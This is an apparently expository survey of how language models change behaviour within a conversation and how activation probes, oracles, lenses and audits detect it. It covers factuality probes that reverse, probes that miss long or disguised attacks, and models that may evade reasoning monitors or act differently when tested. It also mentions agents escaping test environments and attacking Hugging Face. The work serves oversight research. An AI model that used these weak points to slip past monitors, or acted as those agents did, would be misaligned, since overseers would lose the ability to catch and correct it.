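For example, with the invented values a = 1, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, N* is 4² = 16 without steering. Steering with m = 1 lowers it to 3² = 9, and steering with m = −1 raises it to 5² = 25.

| Examples in the prompt | Probability without steering | Probability with m = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
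| 0 | 2% | 5% |
| 4 | 12% | 27% |
| 9 | 27% | 50% |
| 16 | 50% | 73% |
| 25 | 73% | 88% |
| 64 | 98% | 99% |

A tester who stopped at four examples would see the behaviour in about one answer in eight and might conclude that the model was fairly safe.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, with five personas, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. Each example consisted of a question about whether the model would make a certain statement and the answer that fitted the persona. They varied the number of examples from 0 to 128 and the steering strength over 33 values, then fitted a, b, γ and α to part of the data and predicted the rest. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98. The correlation for the switch point N* was 0.97, compared with 0.91 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B. The formula also worked for Llama 3.1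 70B, which needed fewer examples to adopt a persona, and for a task with swapped labels for financial news.

These figures are impressive, but the test was easier than predicting how a model will respond to a new persona. The held-out data covered new steering strengths, but the formula had already been fitted to the same persona at other strengths. The formula also predicts averages over many sets of examples, not the effect of a single prompt. Steering stopped working at high strengths, where the answers approached 50% whatever the prompt contained, and it had no clear effect on some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct.

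The formula implies that the probability approaches 100% with enough examples, but some results from other experiments don't fit this. GPT-4.1's adoption of the Hitler persona levelled off below 100%, and Gemini's misalignment fell when Liu and colleagues gave it many more examples. A fuller formula would need a term for refusals, or for a model possibly becoming more suspicious as bad examples accumulate.

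The switch point also varies between models. Berczi and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B adopted the Hitler persona fastest, followed by Qwen3-Next 80B and then GPT-OSS 120B. With 32 facts about US presidents, only 40 to 60% of answers were in character. An auditor could use the formula to estimate how many examples a model can receive before a known risk becomes likely, but not to anticipate a behaviour that nobody has thought to measure.

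### Describing activations in words

An analyst who doesn't know what to look for would ideally get a description of the model's internal state in plain language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to provide one. The analyst records activations from the model under study and gives them to the oracle, which is a further-trained copy of a language model, along with a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder token for each recorded activation v. Near the start of the oracle's own calculation, the system adds v to the placeholder's activation h, scaled to the same length:

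h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the oracle answered questions about another model's system prompt, using activations from the conversation. In the second, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text. In the third, it predicted the words just before or after the place where the activations came from. Training an oracle with eight billion weights took only about 10 hours on one high-end processor.

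In one test, the prompt contained a hidden instruction. The researchers used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that others had trained to follow such instructions without revealing them. The instructions were written in base64, a simple encoding that turns text into letters and digits. The oracle identified the hidden instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On a task where the secret was a word from fine-tuning, the figures were 21% and 4%.

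The test with encoded instructions is closer to an in-context change than the other test, but it is rather artificial, because anyone with the prompt could decode the instruction in seconds. A monitor usually has the whole conversation, so an oracle that only recovers what the text contains adds little. An oracle would be more useful if it reported how the model has responded to the text, for example that the model is treating a set of biographical facts as its own identity.

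Oracles can also describe the difference between two sets of activations. Karvonen and colleagues subtracted a base model's activations from those of a version fine-tuned on bad advice, with both models given the same harmless prompt, and the oracle could often identify the advice's topic. It did about as well as a specialised method that needed tuning for each case, although its training had included no such differences. A natural next step would be to give the oracle the difference between a single model's activations with and without a long conversation in its context.

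An oracle can suggest something the analyst had not considered, especially in response to an open question. Karvonen and colleagues warn that it often guesses wrong and answers even when it has little evidence, because they did not train it to express uncertainty. It also does not explain how it reached its answer. An analyst should therefore treat its descriptions as leads to check by other means, such as removing the suspected cause and running the model again.

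Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, took a different approach that needs no second language model. Their Jacobian lens improves on the logit lens, which treats an activation from the middle of a model as if it came from the end. The new method first estimates what the later layers would do with it. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activation would change the final layer's activations, at the same token and at all later ones. They average the result over a thousand varied prompts to get a matrix J, and read an activation h with

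lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J h))

where W_U is the matrix that turns final activations into token scores and norm is the model's usual rescaling step. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. The averaging matters because on a single prompt, the calculation would mix the general meaning of an activation with its particular use in that text.

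When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted to five. The lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. It also showed "thoughts" and "consciousness". In another case, the lens indicated that the model had recognised suspicious search results as a prompt injection, an attempt to plant instructions in material the model reads.

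When Claude played a different character, the lens showed words marking its responses as fictional. If this is reliable, it could help distinguish role-play from the deeper kind of change that Berczi and colleagues tried to measure with questions. A monitor might look for conversations in which the model stays in character but these words disappear. The lens also showed words such as "fake" during some safety evaluations, and when the researchers suppressed these representations, the model sometimes behaved badly in ways it otherwise had not.

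The lens doesn't require the analyst to name a concept in advance, so it can reveal a change that nobody suspected. But a person or another model has to read the output, and a 1,000-token conversation in an 80-layer model produces 80,000 ranked lists. The lists are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers, and in the last few they mainly predict the next word. The basic version only covers concepts that correspond to a single token, so it might miss "reckless financial advice" or show it only as scattered fragments.

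Gurnee and colleagues also report that the representations visible to the lens make up a small part of the total. When these were suppressed, the model could still write fluently but did worse at more complex reasoning. A prompt that changed the model's style or its habits of imitation could therefore work largely through activations that the lens doesn't show. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the method on an open model. This is a useful check that the method runs outside Anthropic, but it gives little evidence of how often the method would detect a harmful change in a real conversation.

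## Why fixed probes misread long conversations

A monitor that reads activations can detect in-context changes that weight analysis misses, but it usually relies on a fixed probe. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations. Developers typically train a probe once, on short prompts, and then apply it unchanged to every conversation. This works only if the model represents the property the same way at the end of a long conversation as it did in the training prompts.

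In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found conversations in which, after a few turns, their probe scored false answers as factual and true answers as non-factual.

### Fitting and scoring a factuality probe

Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The researchers prepared two kinds of yes-or-no questions. Generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, should have the same answer in any conversation. The other questions were about the topic of one particular conversation. For both kinds, "yes" was correct about as often as "no", so a probe could not succeed by recognising which word was used.

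For each question, the researchers gave the model both answers in turn, as if it had already replied, and recorded its activation h at the "Yes" or "No" token. They could therefore compare a true answer with a false one even when the model would never have given one of them. They then used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to find the numbers w and b for which

φ(q, a) = w · h + b

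is positive when answer a to question q is factual and negative when it isn't. The vector w is the factuality direction. They fitted it on 90% of the generic questions and kept the rest for testing.

To measure how well the probe separates right answers from wrong ones, they calculated a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(q, right answer) − φ(q, wrong answer)]

Take a single question, "Is the Earth larger than the sun?", with some invented scores.

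| Situation | Score for "No" (right) | Score for "Yes" (wrong) | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty context | 3 | −2 | 5 |
| Both scores fall by 4 | −1 | −6 | 5 |
| The answers change places | −1 | 2 | −3 |

In the second row, the probe still ranks the answers correctly, but both score below zero, so a monitor with its threshold at zero would label both false. Recalibrating the monitor would fix that. In the third row, the wrong answer scores higher than the right one, so no threshold would help.

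### The opposite-day prompt

The first test was a short prompt in which the user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model agrees, and two examples follow, including a claim that the Earth is larger than the sun. Before this prompt, the probe cleanly separated true and false answers to science questions it had not been trained on. The instruction removed much of that separation, and the examples made the margin between true and false answers negative. A direction the researchers had fitted for ethics also reversed. Both results appeared in Qwen3 14B as well, with more noise.

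When the model followed "opposite day" instructions to reverse its answers, the probe's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. The probe may have learned to recognise the answer the model was supposed to give, which in ordinary use is nearly always the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted the probe, adding opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data, still labelled by what is true. The new direction had to separate true from false whether or not the model was reversing its answers. They used this more robust probe in their main tests on conversations.

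### Reversal on the topic of the conversation

They then placed two ready-made conversations in Gemma's context as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, an excerpt from a conversation published in 2024, a model discusses its consciousness. In the other, the model explains the spiritual power of chakras, the energy centres of some Indian traditions, and eventually describes itself as a god.

The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same throughout both conversations, but the margin for questions about the topic became negative. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way, as these accuracy figures show.

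| Questions | Empty context | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | 0% |

Perhaps no one knows the right answers to the questions about consciousness, but the questions about chakras are less ambiguous. After the conversation about chakras, Gemma got every one of them wrong, and the probe tended to score the wrong answers as factual. A monitor that used this probe to catch false statements would miss ones like these. An operator who tested the probe on general facts in the middle of the conversation would still find that it worked.

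The topic questions reversed again when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's side as close to the original as they could, so the effect didn't depend on Gemma reading someone else's words. The pattern also held across the model's layers, starting about a third of the way through, where factuality first becomes readable. The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma, and the 4-billion version showed little change. The problem may therefore get worse as models grow, though the smallest model may also make less use of its context.

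Stories moved the margin far less than the conversations did. After a user asked for a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun and the model supplied one, the margin hardly moved. A story about a language model that becomes conscious and shares the studied model's name moved it more. The stories had different plots from the conversations, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fictional framing as cleanly as Liu and colleagues' comparison of demonstrations with documents isolated the effect of presentation.

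Contrast-Consistent Search, which needs no labelled answers, did no better. It looks for a direction that gives consistent scores to the "yes" and "no" versions of each question. Lampinen and colleagues ran it 100 times and kept the 70 runs that were at least 90% accurate on generic questions in an empty context. After a conversation, many of these runs did worse than chance on the topic questions, and often on the generic ones too.

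The effect of steering could also reverse. The researchers fitted a separate direction at the token just before the answer, where it predicted whether the answer would be "yes". Adding this direction in an empty context made Gemma more likely to say yes to questions about chakras, but adding it after the chakras conversation made Gemma more likely to say no. On the consciousness questions, the effect was about the same before and after. The reversal on chakras is a counterexample to Bigelow and colleagues' assumption that a direction means the same thing in every context.

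The study covers only a few conversations, because each one needed its own set of questions, and it doesn't establish how often ordinary conversations reverse a probe. It does show that a probe can pass a demanding check on its training topic and still be wrong about the subject under discussion.

### Whether the model or the measurement changed

The conversation may have changed what the model represents as true about chakras, which would fit the shifts in stated beliefs that Geng and colleagues measured from models' answers. Alternatively, the probe may always have measured something that usually correlates with truth, rather than truth itself.

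The opposite-day training data rule out a probe that tracks the answer the model is about to give, but the probe could still track something else, such as what the current speaker sincerely claims. Someone who says during opposite day that the Earth is larger than the sun doesn't mean it, but the character in the chakras conversation makes its claims sincerely. A direction for sincere claims would therefore pass the opposite-day test and still reverse in the chakras conversation.

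A probe might also be measuring how well a statement fits the surrounding text. Lampinen and colleagues cite Ravfogel and colleagues, who argue that models can develop truth directions simply because true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements. If the probe measures this fit, it might classify a false claim about chakras as true once the context contains enough similar claims. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* warns that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. It also reports that a probe for what people in a particular era believed was nearly at right angles to its truth probe, which suggests that a model can represent those beliefs separately from truth.

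The best evidence for the stand-in explanation comes from a scripted argument in which two copies of a language model dispute whether they are conscious. Gemma's factuality scores swung back and forth as it took each side. It seems more likely that the scores changed with the role than that the model revised what it represents as true at every change of speaker, though it could in principle do so. Lampinen and colleagues also favour the role-play explanation.

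Another result is harder to classify. The researchers added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation, in which the user reveals that the conversation was an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin on chakras questions moved a long way back towards the correct answers but stayed negative. The margin on generic questions unexpectedly got worse, although Gemma's accuracy on them remained at about 95%.

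Training a new probe at the end of the chakras conversation would not show whether the model had kept a representation of truth that the original probe missed. A strongly negative margin already means that the original probe separates true answers from false ones, so a new probe could succeed just by reversing the sign. A better test would be to train a probe on many conversations with different roles, labelled by what is actually true, and try it on new conversations. If a single direction gave the right answer in all of them, the model must have kept such a representation. Failure would be weaker evidence that the representation had changed, since the information could still be there in a form that a linear probe can't read.

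Researchers have used retraining in this way to study how changes to a model's weights affect probes. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), retrained probes recovered most of the performance that the old ones lost after fine-tuning, so the information had mostly moved. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a case where retrained probes lost accuracy too, which indicates that the information was gone. Either outcome seems possible after a long conversation.

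After the chakras conversation, a tester could get further evidence by giving Gemma a practical task that depends on the medical facts but doesn't mention chakras. If Gemma used the correct facts, the conversation would have changed what it says in character more than which facts it can use. A tester could also alter the activations along a candidate truth direction and check whether the model's reasoning changed to match. Lampinen and colleagues couldn't run this second test with their main probe because they read the activations after the answer was already in the context.

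A reversed score is wrong under either explanation, but the remedy depends on which one is correct. If the model still represents the truth somewhere, a better probe might find it. Otherwise, no probe can, and the monitor has to compare the model's claims with an outside source.

### Separating slow changes from fast ones

The reversals built up over several turns, whereas many interpretability tools look at one token at a time. A sparse autoencoder, one of the most widely used, describes each activation as the sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary that it learns. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show that the usual way of training one amounts to assuming that the features at different tokens are independent:

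P(z₁, z₂, …, z_T) = P(z₁) × P(z₂) × … × P(z_T)

where z_t lists the strength of every feature at token t. Real activations are nothing like this. In the models they studied, the activations of the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in the current one.

Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into two parts:

activation = predictable part + novel part

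An attention layer predicts part of each activation from the earlier tokens, and a sparse autoencoder describes what is left. The researchers trained this system on Gemma 2 2B activations from a billion tokens of text, and it reconstructed them about as accurately as ordinary autoencoders. They then separated the activations into slowly and quickly changing components and measured how similar each method's output was to each component, on a scale from 0 to 1.

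| Output | Similarity to slow component | Similarity to fast component |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary sparse autoencoders | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |

An analyst using ordinary features would therefore track slow changes rather poorly, and a model's role in a conversation probably changes slowly. In 1,000 chat transcripts, the predictable part separated the user's text from the assistant's and followed a smooth path from token to token, while ordinary features changed abruptly. But Lubana and colleagues used only the first 350 tokens of each transcript, and most of these excerpts contained a single exchange, so the test provides little evidence about changes that take several turns. Training was also unstable on Llama until they changed how they limited the number of active features, and in a deeper layer of that model the predictable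 part no longer dominated.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, propose a simpler system, which learns how long each feature should last. If a is the feature's new activation at token t, its stored value h is

h_t = λ h_{t−1} + (1 − λ) a_t

The contribution of a past activation halves at every token when λ = 0.5, about every 69 tokens when λ = 0.99, and about every 693 tokens at the upper limit of 0.999. Giving each feature its own λ adds about 16,000 numbers, while Temporal Feature Analysis with a dictionary of the same size adds about a billion. Luo and colleagues also report that their system reconstructs activations more accurately on an equal budget.

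They tested it on prompt injection, using records of an AI agent doing banking, travel and office tasks. In some records, the agent had read material containing a malicious instruction. The team kept only failed attacks, so that a probe couldn't succeed by detecting the malicious action. They ran the records through Gemma 2 2B, trained a probe at the last token of the untrusted material, and applied the same probe up to 350 tokens later.

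Fast features and ordinary autoencoders gave the strongest signal at the training position, but their accuracy fell towards chance with distance from it. The slowest 1% of features kept a clearer signal, and steering with them had the largest effect on Gemma's answer when the researchers asked whether an injection had occurred. But Gemma only read these records, so the experiment did not test how the injection affected the agent.

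This helps when a signal fades, but in the chakras conversation the signal was still present and pointed the wrong way. A feature can last for hundreds of tokens and still change its relation to the truth. Neither system has been through Lampinen and colleagues' test.

### Tracking distance from the assistant

If role-play causes the reversals, a monitor could track the role directly. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that distinguishes a model's usual assistant persona from other characters. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, using five system prompts and 240 questions for each. They averaged the activations for each role and defined

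Assistant Axis = average as the default assistant − average over the played roles

The further a response lies along this axis, the more the model is behaving as its usual assistant. In all three models, the axis was close to the main direction along which the roles differed.

They then had other models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The tested models stayed near the assistant end during coding and writing help, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, even though there was no deliberate attempt to make them misbehave.

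The latest user message mattered most, rather than the gradual build-up that the word "drift" suggests. A regression on the content of that message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous response. The model can also move back. In one case, a prompt made Qwen play a broker of insider information. After the user asked several practical how-to questions, Qwen's activations returned to the normal range, and it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the attempts.

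Lu and colleagues tested whether distance from the assistant predicts harm. They combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to make 2,750 opening turns, and followed each with 440 harmful requests. The absolute correlation between position on the axis after the first turn and the rate of harmful answers in the second was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounted for roughly 15 to 27% of the variation. Models near the assistant end rarely gave harmful answers. Farther away, the rate depended heavily on the character. For example, a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel, although both were about equally far from the assistant.

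The team also used the axis to hold models in place. Their method, activation capping, changes an activation h only when its component along the axis v falls below a limit τ:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

If v has length 1, τ is 5 and the component is 2, the formula adds 3v to bring the component up to 5. If the component is already 7, nothing changes. Capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 cut harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. But these jailbreaks worked at least 65% of the time without capping, so about a quarter would still work after a 60% cut. In a replayed conversation where Llama had encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts, the capped model recognised the signs of distress.

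None of the three models was a frontier model or used extended reasoning, and the users were simulated. The team also computed the axis as a fixed direction from answers to single questions, so what it measures could in principle change during a long conversation, as happened with the factuality direction. The axis's link with harmful answers is some evidence that it stays meaningful, but the experiment that found this link lasted only two turns.

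The axis could still help show when to distrust another probe. If a model has moved far from the persona it had when developers trained a factuality probe, the probe's scores deserve less confidence. Lu and colleagues did not test this use. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) explores the related idea that probes aimed at persona states may transfer to new situations better than probes trained on raw activations.

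Persona measurements can be hard to check independently. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), people chatted with a model while a display tracked its traits. One participant ignored the display and gave the model the highest possible empathy rating, although its measured empathy was negative on every turn. The study counts this as the participant's error. But the replies read as supportive, and if the measure had shifted during the conversation, the participant could have been right.

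### Probes for very long inputs

A probe can also fail on a long input even when the activations still mean the same thing. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The simplest version scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score 10, and all other tokens score zero. The average is 1 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but about 0.001 in one of 900,000 tokens.

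The long test prompts hid a harmful request before, after or between whole codebases. To prevent dilution, the probe the team chose for further experiments computes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps only the highest result. The table gives the share of attacks each classifier missed and the share of harmless long prompts it flagged.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
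| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe with plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

An attention probe learns which tokens to give more weight, but it still averages over the whole prompt, and it missed nearly nine in ten long attacks. Training it on long prompts fixed this but took 22 times as much compute. The selected probe did almost as well after training only on shorter material. Taking the highest score instead of an average can cause false alarms, because a very long prompt contains more harmless text that could trigger the probe. One variant caught every long attack but also flagged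 82% of harmless long prompts.

Dilution was therefore largely a design problem, and Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini. Conversations that begin innocently and become malicious over several turns remained difficult. The selected probe missed about a quarter of these, even though its training data included multi-turn attacks. It also missed over 40% of the attacks that another model had disguised inside a narrative. Some of the multi-turn misses may have occurred because activations changed their meaning during the conversation, but the experiment can't separate this from ambiguity in the conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text itself, missed 13.5% of the multi-turn attacks.

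The team got its lowest error by combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe decides the clear cases alone and passes the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini. This relies on the probe being uncertain when it is likely to be wrong. A probe whose direction had reversed could be confidently wrong and so never pass the conversation to Gemini.

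## What auditors and monitors need to examine

An auditor who has a model's weights can check whether the file in use is the one that passed an earlier examination. An auditor who also has the base model's weights may find that fine-tuning added a particular behaviour. But the auditor can't tell from either result how the model will respond to a system prompt that a customer writes next month.

It is easier to confirm from the weights that a behaviour is present than that it is absent. If an auditor finds a suspicious direction in a weight difference and then gets the model to show the suspected behaviour, its presence is hard to dispute. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence of absence. Goworek and colleagues found that Astra never identified the trigger, even when it correctly picked out a poisoned model from the weights, so a customer could not have learned from its answer which phrase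 to avoid.

The table lists some statements an auditor might sign and what would support them.

| Statement | Evidence for it | When it expires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The weights in use are the ones we examined | Matching checksums | When the developer updates the model |
| Fine-tuning gave this model a certain behaviour | A weight difference, plus a test that brings out the behaviour | When the developer updates the model |
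| The model rarely fails in this kind of context | Tests on a sample of such contexts | When the model, its prompt, its tools or its users change |
| Nothing went wrong in this session | Records from the session itself | It never covers another session |

People who use a model through a developer's website or programming interface can't compare checksums, because they don't have the file. Liu and colleagues note that the version behind a closed model's name can change, so they saved the access date and raw output of every run. Without records like these, a customer who notices a change in behaviour can't easily tell whether the developer replaced the weights or something in the context changed.

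### Where weight analysis is most useful

Weight analysis is most useful to someone who downloads an open-weight model from a stranger. They have the weights and can often get the base model, but they don't have the training data and don't know what a trigger might look like.

Zhong and Raghunathan show the advantage on a model that another team had poisoned through human feedback. They built probes from pairs of contrasting instructions, such as a request for cheerful words and a request for curses. The probes could distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones but could not tell whether a prompt contained the trigger. One direction from the weight difference in an early layer cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it, whether or not the request was harmful. In a real audit, nobody would know which of more than a thousand directions to check, so the full system monitors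 them all.

Zhong and Raghunathan also cite AxBench, a 2025 comparison of activation-based methods by Wu and colleagues. When the share of examples containing the target concept fell from half to 1%, the F1 score dropped from 0.702 to 0.239 for sparse autoencoders and from 0.695 to 0.038 for principal component analysis. F1 combines how many true cases a method finds with how many of its alarms are correct. Part of the drop occurs because even a good detector's alarms can be mostly false when true cases are rare, as with Kabra and colleagues' backdoor oracle. A weight-based monitor looking for rare events has the same problem, so it also needs a very low false-positive rate.

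Auditors can also read weights without running the model. Goworek and colleagues link interest in such audits to recent cases of language models escaping their test environments. But reading weights is currently slow and unreliable. When Qwen3.8-27B compared two models with 190 million weights each, some runs reached the 300-turn limit, after about 10 million input tokens and 150,000 output tokens.

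### The system around the model

The same weights can behave very differently in two products, so an audit has to cover the whole deployed system: the weights, the system prompt, the memory, the tools and the context lengths users will reach. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its published account of testing and safety for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes the two as configurations of one model. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. An auditor could not determine from a weight analysis which set of safeguards a particular customer has.

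A developer can also build a new product on a model after releasing it. On September 29, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to its system card for GPT-6 Astra about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Such an agent may accumulate far more context than a short chat contains, so tests of short chats would be poor evidence of how it behaves.

Liu and colleagues found that adding a system message or changing the source of the harmful text could make a large difference. They criticise safety analyses for often treating text from different sources as interchangeable, although real products combine these sources in one context.

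Auditors can't test every combination of system prompt, memory, tools and context length. Four system prompts, three states of memory, five sets of tools and four context lengths make 240 versions of the system. Testing each on 3,000 contexts would take 720,000 runs, and all of them would have to be repeated after every update to the model. Auditors therefore have to choose which combinations to test, and a useful report would state which ones they covered, so that a customer with a different set-up knows the results may not apply.

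### What 3,000 clean tests establish

Suppose an auditor runs the system on 3,000 contexts, chosen independently and at random from one kind of use, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce a clean sample at least 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

which is p ≈ 0.1%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the system fails in no more than about one in a thousand contexts of this kind. For any large sample without failures, the bound is close to 3 divided by the sample size.

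| Contexts tested without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Daily failures this allows in a million sessions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower, or zero. But a service with a million sessions a day could have 1,000 daily failures and still have a reasonable chance of passing the test with 3,000 contexts. A single failure in the sample would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

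The calculation assumes the tests are independent. If the auditor tried 30 prompts 100 times each, and failure depended mostly on the prompt, the effective sample size would be closer to 30 than to 3,000, and the bound would be nearly 10%. For this reason, Liu and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling the questions and the sets of examples, rather than treating their 640 responses per condition as independent.

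The 0.1% bound also holds only if the auditor recognises every failure. In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues' grading model caught about 85% of the responses that human raters considered misaligned. With a grader like that, the bound rises to about 0.12%. In a smaller check that included many hard cases, the grader caught 14 of 34, which would give a bound of about 0.24%.

The bound covers only the kinds of context in the sample. Suppose 2% of the million daily sessions are very long. A representative sample of 3,000 would include about 60 long sessions, and 60 clean tests only show that the failure rate in long sessions is below about 5%. That allows around 1,000 failures a day among the 20,000 long sessions. If the auditor tested only short sessions, the sample gives no bound for long ones. An auditor who gave Liu and colleagues' financial advice to Gemini only as documents would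 also have missed nearly all the misalignment that it caused as demonstrations.

People who want the system to fail will look for contexts that make it fail. Even if they chose contexts at random, 1,000 independent attempts at a failure rate of 0.1% would give them a 63% chance of causing at least one failure, and they could then share the context that worked. Audits therefore need deliberate attacks as well as the random sample. These attacks can show that a failure exists, but not how often it will happen in ordinary use.

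A test context may also be recognisable as a test. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic's assessment underestimated how aware the model was that it was being evaluated. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, running more recognisable tests won't show how it behaves in real use. Taking test contexts from real use, with the users' permission, or building them from real records would help.

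### What each layer of monitoring adds

An audit estimates how a model will usually behave, while a monitor examines a particular session. The monitor can read the model's input text, activations and output text, and the actions that follow.

| Layer | What it adds | Main cost | Who can get access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Context text | What the model has read, and from which source | Another model may have to read everything | The application's operator, and the user in part |
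| Activations | Signs of how the model is processing the text | Little computing for a simple probe, but much work to train and recheck it | Whoever runs the model |
| Outputs and written reasoning | What the model says and, sometimes, why | A grader for every response | The operator, though developers may hide the reasoning |
| Actions | What the model actually did to files, accounts and servers | Logs that the model can't alter | Whoever runs the tools or the affected systems |

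Monitors can look for the cause of an in-context change in the context text, but the text doesn't show how the model responds to it. A monitor that recognises bad text can therefore miss a harmful persona built from innocuous facts, and it may raise an alarm over a document that the model rightly discounts.

Activations can help with that question, and reading them takes little extra computation because the model has to compute them anyway. Llama-3-70B performs about 140 billion arithmetic operations per token, roughly two for each weight. A linear probe on one of its activations, a vector of 8,192 numbers, adds about 16,000. Storing the activations is much more demanding. At 2 bytes per number, saving one vector from each of the 80 layers takes 1.3 megabytes per token, or about 168 gigabytes for a context of 128,000 tokens. An operator will normally read a few of them as the model runs and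 discard the rest. To examine the others later, an investigator has to run the same weights on the same text again, so the operator needs to keep both. The meaning of the probe's readings may also change during the conversation, as happened with factuality.

Outputs and actions are closest to the harm a monitor is supposed to prevent, but a monitor that checks actions only after they are completed may be too late to prevent it. The operator can require approval before consequential actions, such as sending money or deleting files, although this slows the work.

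Some models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors can read it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra warns that models of this class could evade this monitoring under adversarial conditions. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to do so. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, and reports that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. These findings suggest that written reasoning is still useful to monitors, but finding nothing wrong in it is weaker evidence that a model is behaving well, because the model may be able to evade the monitor.

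Operators can control costs by running checks that need little compute on every session and more demanding ones on sessions that look suspicious, as Google's researchers did with their probes for Gemini. It would also make sense to review some sessions at random, because a session that a probe wrongly scores as safe with high confidence never gets the second check. With a million sessions a day, reviewing one in a thousand means 1,000 reviews a day. After 30 days without a failure, the operator would have an upper bound of about 0.01% on the failure rate, based on real contexts instead of an auditor's guess at them. This only works if the reviewers can recognise failures and the system and its users haven't changed much in the meantime.

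### Context that outlasts a session

A monitor that treats each session separately can miss a change that passes between them. Suppose an assistant saves notes m at the end of one session, and the application puts them at the start of the next. The model then computes

y = f(θ, m + c)

where c is the new conversation. If the notes contain a bad instruction, it can affect the new session even though c is harmless and the weights are the same as before. Shared documents work in the same way, except that one session can affect other people's sessions. So do messages between agents, which can reach a session that is already under way.

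A small susceptibility can matter much more when sessions read text written by other sessions. Suppose 20 later sessions read each bad note, and 4% of them write a similar one. Each note then leads to 0.8 new ones on average, so the problem dies out. If 6% of them write one, each note leads to 1.2 new ones, and the number of bad notes grows. Auditors who test single sessions might not detect the difference between a 4% rate and a 6% rate, or might not consider it important.

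The largest documented case of agents influencing each other through stored text comes from July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The three investigators, one on contract from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI.

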